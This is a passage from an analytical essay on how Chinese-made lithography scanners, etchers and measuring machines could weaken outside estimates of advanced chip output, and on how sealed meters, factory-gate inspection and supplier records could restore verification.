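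The scanner is therefore unproven for advanced chips. Reuters' source said it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that building a handful of machines is different from building ones that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. SMEE's record also justifies caution. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one client's SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the fab.

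The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese scanners will start making 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale in the mid-2030s, with a range from 2032 to 2038, based on how long ASML and its customers took. Both could be right, because a scanner good enough for 28 nm chips would probably arrive years before one good enough for 7 nm. The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June, before news of Aishengna's production, but it already assumed that Yuliangsheng would have a machine like the NXT:1950i in 2027.

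Aishengna also depends on foreign suppliers. It imports many critical components from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and supply delays have held production to about five machines in 2026. The Financial Times reports that the new scanner uses Zeiss lenses.

China's EUV effort relies even more on foreign parts. Engineers built the Shenzhen prototype, finished in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines and the second-hand market. When Reuters reported on it that December, it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. The official target for the first chips is 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. UBS doubts that China will develop EUV machines within the next decade, and the AI Futures Project's estimates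 for large-scale 5 nm production with Chinese EUV machines range from 2037 to 2044.

### What etchers and measuring machines hide

If foreign companies still service all of a fab's scanners, an outsider can calculate the same upper limit on its advanced output from the scanner passes, even if the fab replaces every stripper, cleaner and etcher with a Chinese one.

The replacements do blur one clue to what the fab is making, the ratio of etching to lithography. Suppose the counters on foreign tools show 1.2 etches for every exposure, which suggests ordinary chips. If Chinese etchers, which those counters miss, did 40 per cent of the fab's etching, the true ratio would be 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2, which suggests a lot of multi-patterning. An analyst who did not know the Chinese share could not tell which ratio was right.

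American toolmakers had already lost much of this information about the most advanced fabs when they withdrew their engineers in 2022. SMIC reportedly has some foreign machines sitting idle because it can no longer get parts and service for them. At the most advanced fabs, a Chinese etcher mainly replaces a machine that nobody outside was monitoring, or one from Tokyo Electron. American companies still have a lot to lose at ordinary fabs. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned about $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*.

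Switching to Chinese measuring machines would remove a similar clue. Fabs that split a layer between several exposures (multi-patterning) have to check alignment more often, so heavy use of KLA's overlay-measuring machines suggests multi-patterning. Chinese machines have a share of about 25 per cent, so the clue is still usable where KLA has access.

### What 25 scanners could hide

Chinese scanners are different, because an outsider no longer sees all the passes. The share of passes that goes unseen is:

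hidden share = D × p ÷ (F + D × p)

The hidden share of scanner passes is pD ÷ (F + pD), where F is the number of foreign scanners, all of which outsiders can still monitor, D is the number of Chinese scanners, and p is the number of passes a Chinese scanner makes in a year divided by the number a foreign one makes. If F is 300 (a little below the count of imports), D is 25 (the planned production for 2026 and 2027 together) and p is 0.5, the hidden share is 12.5 ÷ 312.5, or 4 per cent.

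That is small enough to disappear in the error of any estimate based on spare parts, but it matters more for advanced chips, which use only a small share of China's passes. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will make 720,000 advanced wafers a year, which would take 28.8 million passes at 40 per wafer. A busy foreign scanner makes about 1.75 million passes a year, so the whole fleet in this example makes about 547 million. SMIC's advanced wafers account for 5 per cent of those. The 25 Chinese scanners would make 21.9 million passes, enough for 547,000 advanced wafers, or about three-quarters of the forecast.

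| Productivity of a Chinese scanner (p) | Hidden share of passes | Advanced wafers a year from 25 scanners | Compared with SMIC's 720,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 109,000 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 2.0% | 273,000 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 547,000 | 76% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1,094,000 | 152% |

The comparison depends on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is right. If SMIC can make only the 20,000 wafers a month that TD Cowen expected for 2025, 25 scanners at half productivity could more than double its capacity. The scanners would matter less if SMIC's capacity is larger than SemiAnalysis estimates, or if Hua Hong also makes 7 nm chips, as TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) reported it would.

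These figures assume the machines work well on the finest layers. In 2027 they will probably handle very little production, because the first deliveries are for testing, three companies will share them, and Aishengna may miss its target of 20. Even a new etcher or deposition machine usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from installation to full production on a leading line, according to Tom's Hardware. A scanner that arrived in December 2027 and took as long would be ready in the second half of 2029.

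### Why the upper limit fails early

A fab could make the count inaccurate by using Chinese scanners only for its easier layers. Of the 34 or so immersion exposures in a 7 nm process, about 23 print the finest wires and the connections between layers, by Jones's count. The other 11 are easier, and a fab could print them on Chinese scanners while keeping its ASML machines for the 23. At SMIC's forecast output, those 11 exposures would amount to 7.9 million passes a year, which would take only nine Chinese scanners at half productivity.

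The foreign scanners would then make 23 passes on each advanced wafer, or 16.6 million in total. An inspector who assumed at least 30 passes per wafer would calculate an upper limit of 552,000 wafers, when the fab had made 720,000. Lowering the divisor to 23 would correct the limit, as long as inspectors knew which layers the Chinese machines could not print. Each improvement in Chinese scanners would lower the divisor again, and once they could print every layer, inspectors could no longer use the count of foreign passes to set a limit on output.

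Chinese scanners can also spoil estimates by printing only ordinary chips. In the earlier inspection example, 17.5 million passes and 1.15 million wafers counted at the door meant 200,000 advanced wafers. Suppose that Chinese scanners printed 200,000 of the ordinary wafers and nobody counted their 2 million passes. The same readings would then mean:

(17.5 million − 10 × 950,000) ÷ 30 ≈ 267,000

The fab would have made a third more advanced wafers than the inspectors estimated, though still no more than their upper limit. Two or three Chinese scanners at half productivity would be enough to cause this gap, even if none of them printed a 7 nm layer.

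For several years, however, outsiders will probably lose more information when foreign scanners go out of contact than when Chinese ones arrive. If U is the number of foreign scanners that outsiders can no longer monitor, the formula becomes:

hidden share = (U + D × p) ÷ (F + D × p)

| Situation, with p at 0.5 | Foreign scanners out of view | Chinese scanners | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese plan for 2027 met | 0 of 300 | 25 | 4% |
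| 20 more Chinese scanners a year until the end of 2030 | 0 of 300 | 85 | 12% |
| 2027, one foreign scanner in ten out of view | 30 of 300 | 25 | 14% |
| 2027, half the foreign scanners out of view | 150 of 300 | 25 | 52% |

A foreign scanner that outsiders can no longer monitor also hides more than a Chinese one, because they already know it can print 7 nm layers. If the MATCH Act ended ASML's visits to SMIC, outsiders might lose sight of all the 17 or so busy scanners that could handle SMIC's advanced output at the same time, long before Chinese scanners were ready to replace them.

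Chinese EUV scanners would do the most damage to monitoring, if they ever worked. EUV could replace the 23 finest immersion exposures on a 7 nm wafer, leaving about 11, and a 28 nm wafer needs about ten. Even with a perfect count of every immersion scanner in China, an observer could not then tell 7 nm production from 28 nm production.

### What outsiders would still see

Foreign suppliers would still have some information about the Chinese machines. If every Aishengna scanner needs a particular Japanese component, the supplier's deliveries, minus any parts Aishengna still has in stock, limit how many scanners it can have built. The Japanese government could collect the delivery figures through export licences. It could use them to estimate the size of the Chinese fleet, but would learn little about the fleet's use unless the part wore out with each exposure, as laser chambers do. If the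 scanners used Chinese lasers, from a company such as Beijing RSLaser, foreign suppliers would no longer receive orders for those chambers.

Photoresist may last longer as a source of information, although chemical companies supply it, not toolmakers. Every exposure needs a fresh coat, whoever built the scanner. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of the resists for DUV scanners below 1 per cent. If a coat takes two millilitres, a plausible amount, SMIC's 28.8 million advanced passes would use about 58,000 litres a year. A fab with hidden scanners would have to buy resist for them too. Resist usually spoils within months, so a fab cannot stockpile it for years as it can laser chambers. But a buyer could route orders through other companies, and China has a reason to develop its own resists.

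The earlier check against Tokyo Electron's list of tracks would also work for Chinese scanners, at least until Chinese toolmakers sold more tracks of their own.

The foreign fleet is also still growing. China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, according to a TrendForce figure in the Russian outlet CNews, nearly five times the number of scanners Aishengna hopes to build in 2027. If imports stopped, the foreign machines would keep running for many more years but would need more maintenance as they aged. Without ASML's help, plants would strip some for parts to repair the others, so the number of foreign scanners in the formula would fall even if nobody bought a Chinese one.

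Chinese toolmakers collect information of their own. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports a claim by AMEC, which specialises in etchers, that fabs had installed more than 8,800 of its process chambers on over 220 production lines worldwide by the end of June 2026, so the company must keep records of installations. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers give local toolmakers the data, formulas and parameters they use on leading foreign machines, to help the toolmakers tune their own machines. If this is common, Chinese toolmakers may see recipes that fabs have always hidden from ASML. The practice may still be patchy, since TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* identifies the lack of a deep feedback loop with fabs as the main barrier to using Chinese machines on advanced lines.

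All these records are under Chinese jurisdiction. Beijing could learn more about its own fabs than before while foreign governments learned less. Under a negotiated agreement, China could offer the records as supporting evidence, and inspectors could check whether Naura's etching counts were consistent with the scanner counts. But the Chinese state could edit both sets, particularly at a company like Aishengna, which it owns outright.

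### Meters on Chinese machines

The sealed meter from the earlier inspection scheme would avoid that problem because it does not depend on the scanner's own software. If both governments agreed to it, the meter would replace the service engineer's reading of the wafer counter. It would not detect a new building across the road or a production line that the fab was preparing for more scanners.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed design for metering Chinese scanners. The hardest problem is likely to be finding all of them because, unlike with ASML's scanners, the declaration and the maker's list would both come from the Chinese state. Even a perfect meter on every declared machine would not reveal an undeclared one. A single hidden scanner at half productivity could print about 22,000 advanced wafers a year, enough to supply dies for 400,000 to 700,000 Ascend processors by the earlier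 estimates of die size and yield.

Inspectors could deal with this by counting scanners as they leave the factory, as they did with missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. At 20 machines a year, a small team could watch Aishengna's gates, fix a meter to each scanner and record which fab received it. Scanners are also hard to smuggle out, because each one weighs many tonnes and fills several large crates. China could still assemble scanners at a secret site, so inspectors would also need the Japanese suppliers' delivery figures. If the suppliers had shipped parts for 30 scanners and inspectors had fixed meters to 25, China would have to show them the other five sets of parts or explain where they had gone.

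A state that designs its own scanner could also give it a second wafer entrance that the meter does not cover. Inspectors could take apart a scanner chosen at random and put a counter on the track, which coats each wafer before exposure. The track's count should nearly match the meter's. If the track coated 10 per cent more wafers than the meter recorded, the difference would need an explanation.

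Inspectors would also have to calibrate the meters. A Chinese scanner may use a different slit, scan speed or laser, so a figure of 28,500 pulses per pass might not apply. Inspectors could run 100 blank wafers through the machine and read both counters. A meter that missed one wafer in 20 at random would have a 0.6 per cent chance of counting all 100. The test would not catch a meter altered to miscount only after the inspectors left, so they would need to replace a few meters at random and examine the old ones.

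Chinese officials would object that the readings reveal how good the scanner is. Aishengna has not disclosed the scanner's throughput, and a daily count from one machine would show it. A monthly total for a whole fab would hide it in a plant with many ASML machines, but not in one with only Chinese scanners. Such a fab could run a few scanners slowly to disguise their speed, though this would reduce its output.

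Beijing has most to gain from an agreement while its fabs still need ASML's parts and engineers, and that need will shrink as Chinese scanners improve. Fitting the meters would also be easiest now, before there are many machines, because adding one to a scanner already on a 7 nm line would mean stopping the line and recalibrating the machine. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Chipmaking Equipment Quality Standard to Boost Industry Competitiveness* reported that China set its first quality-management standard for chip equipment in November 2026, with Naura leading the work. Regulators could use a later standard to require a place for a sealed meter on every new scanner, and could refuse to approve fabs that bought machines without one.
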